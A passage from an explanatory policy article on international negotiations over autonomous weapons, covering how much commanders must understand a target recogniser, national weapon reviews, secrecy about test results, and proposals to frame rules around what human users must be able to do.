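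The recogniser from the earlier examples shows how far apart two honest governments could be. It matches 95% of tanks and 1% of other vehicles. Suppose one army considers the user's knowledge sufficient only where at least 90% of expected matches are tanks, and another is satisfied with 50%. If s is the required share, the army can use the weapon as long as the number of other vehicles per tank is no higher than:

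95 × (1 − s) / s

For the first army this is about 10.6 other vehicles per tank, and for the second it is 95. Both armies could truthfully say that their commanders sufficiently understood the weapon, though the second would use it in traffic about nine times as heavy.

Defenders of vague standards can rightly point out that the law of war is full of them. It sets no figure for "excessive" civilian harm or "feasible" precautions, and any fixed figure would be wrong for many attacks. But such words become clearer when courts, investigators and other governments examine how people have applied them. Armies keep most of the relevant evidence about autonomous weapons secret, so "sufficient" may stay vague for much longer.

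Australia's delegate suggested a more useful reading of the word, which is that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement the law requires. Commanders could ask whether anything they still don't know might change their decision. Suppose a commander thinks an attack will hit between zero and two civilian vehicles, and would consider it lawful even at two. Learning the exact number would not change the decision. If the plausible range runs from zero to 20 and the attack would be unlawful above five, the commander needs to know more or search a smaller area.

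Armies can still reach different answers under this approach, because their commanders will weigh civilian harm differently. But an investigator can ask for two specific things, the range the commander had in mind and the evidence for it. The approach works badly when the danger comes from an object no one thought to test, because the commander's range would leave that object out.

### What weapon reviews can settle

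The Lords committee heard in 2023 that few states have lawyers review each weapon, though governments that resist new rules often say theirs already do. Britain does not publish the results of its individual reviews. The Geneva discussions suggest that this will change slowly. A paragraph in the December draft encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain considered that exchange the most valuable part of the paragraph.

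Ukraine's delegate argued that reviews are becoming an international standard. Some countries have effective review procedures without having joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review, while some parties to it have none. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, insisted that each state should conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. It also said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to these, outsiders might be unable to check whether a system trained to recognise targets was tested on the right terrain, seasons and angles.

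Governments have a legitimate military reason for secrecy here. If a government disclosed that its munition mistakes cranes for tanks, an enemy could use cranes as decoys. But a government could publish how its reviewers test for false matches, how many kinds of object they try and what operators must learn, without publishing the results. Allies that use the same weapon could share the results privately.

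Reviewers must also decide when an update needs a new review. Britain proposed the word "material" for changes serious enough to require one, and the Chair used that term in his September draft. But a retrained recogniser can keep the same accuracy score while mistaking different vehicles for tanks, and a reviewer who looks only at the scores might find no material change.

Even a careful review is limited, because the reviewers belong to the government that wants the weapon. They can establish what testers know about it and require the army to pass that on. But they examine the weapon before anyone knows everywhere it will be used, so they cannot determine whether a commander will understand enough about a particular attack.

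### Rules about what a person must be able to do

Moyes thinks rules should state what the human user must be able to do rather than name technologies. The words dropped in September describe qualities of a machine. To apply them, governments would need to agree on what makes software explainable, and engineers may change the answer within a few years. A duty to understand what will trigger force applies equally to a landmine's spring, a tank recogniser and a language model that interprets a typed order.

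This reply answers well the British objection that the technical terms have no settled legal meaning. It would also fix the gap in the clause on mission parameters, because a commander who cannot say what the weapon will strike after it has been learning for 40 minutes does not understand its trigger, whatever the authorised parameters are. It also puts the duty on users, whereas "can be understood" leaves open who must understand.

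It does not remove the word "sufficiently", which Moyes also uses. Article 36 acknowledged in 2016 that its list of elements did not settle what form of control would be sufficient, and offered the list as a framework for states to work out shared standards. Describing a human ability has the advantage of letting governments examine it through cases. They can describe a specific commander, weapon and place to lawyers from several countries and ask what that commander would need to know.

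Delegates have already had some practice with realistic scenarios for using autonomous weapons. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that UNIDIR ran four workshops on them during the Group's last week, each of which included legal questions. States that cannot agree on a definition of "sufficient" might still agree that someone using an autonomous weapon to hunt two tanks around a town must know whether its target profile also matches buses. They could attach a set of such cases to the instrument they now have two years to develop, and national reviewers would then have to explain any decision that departed from them.
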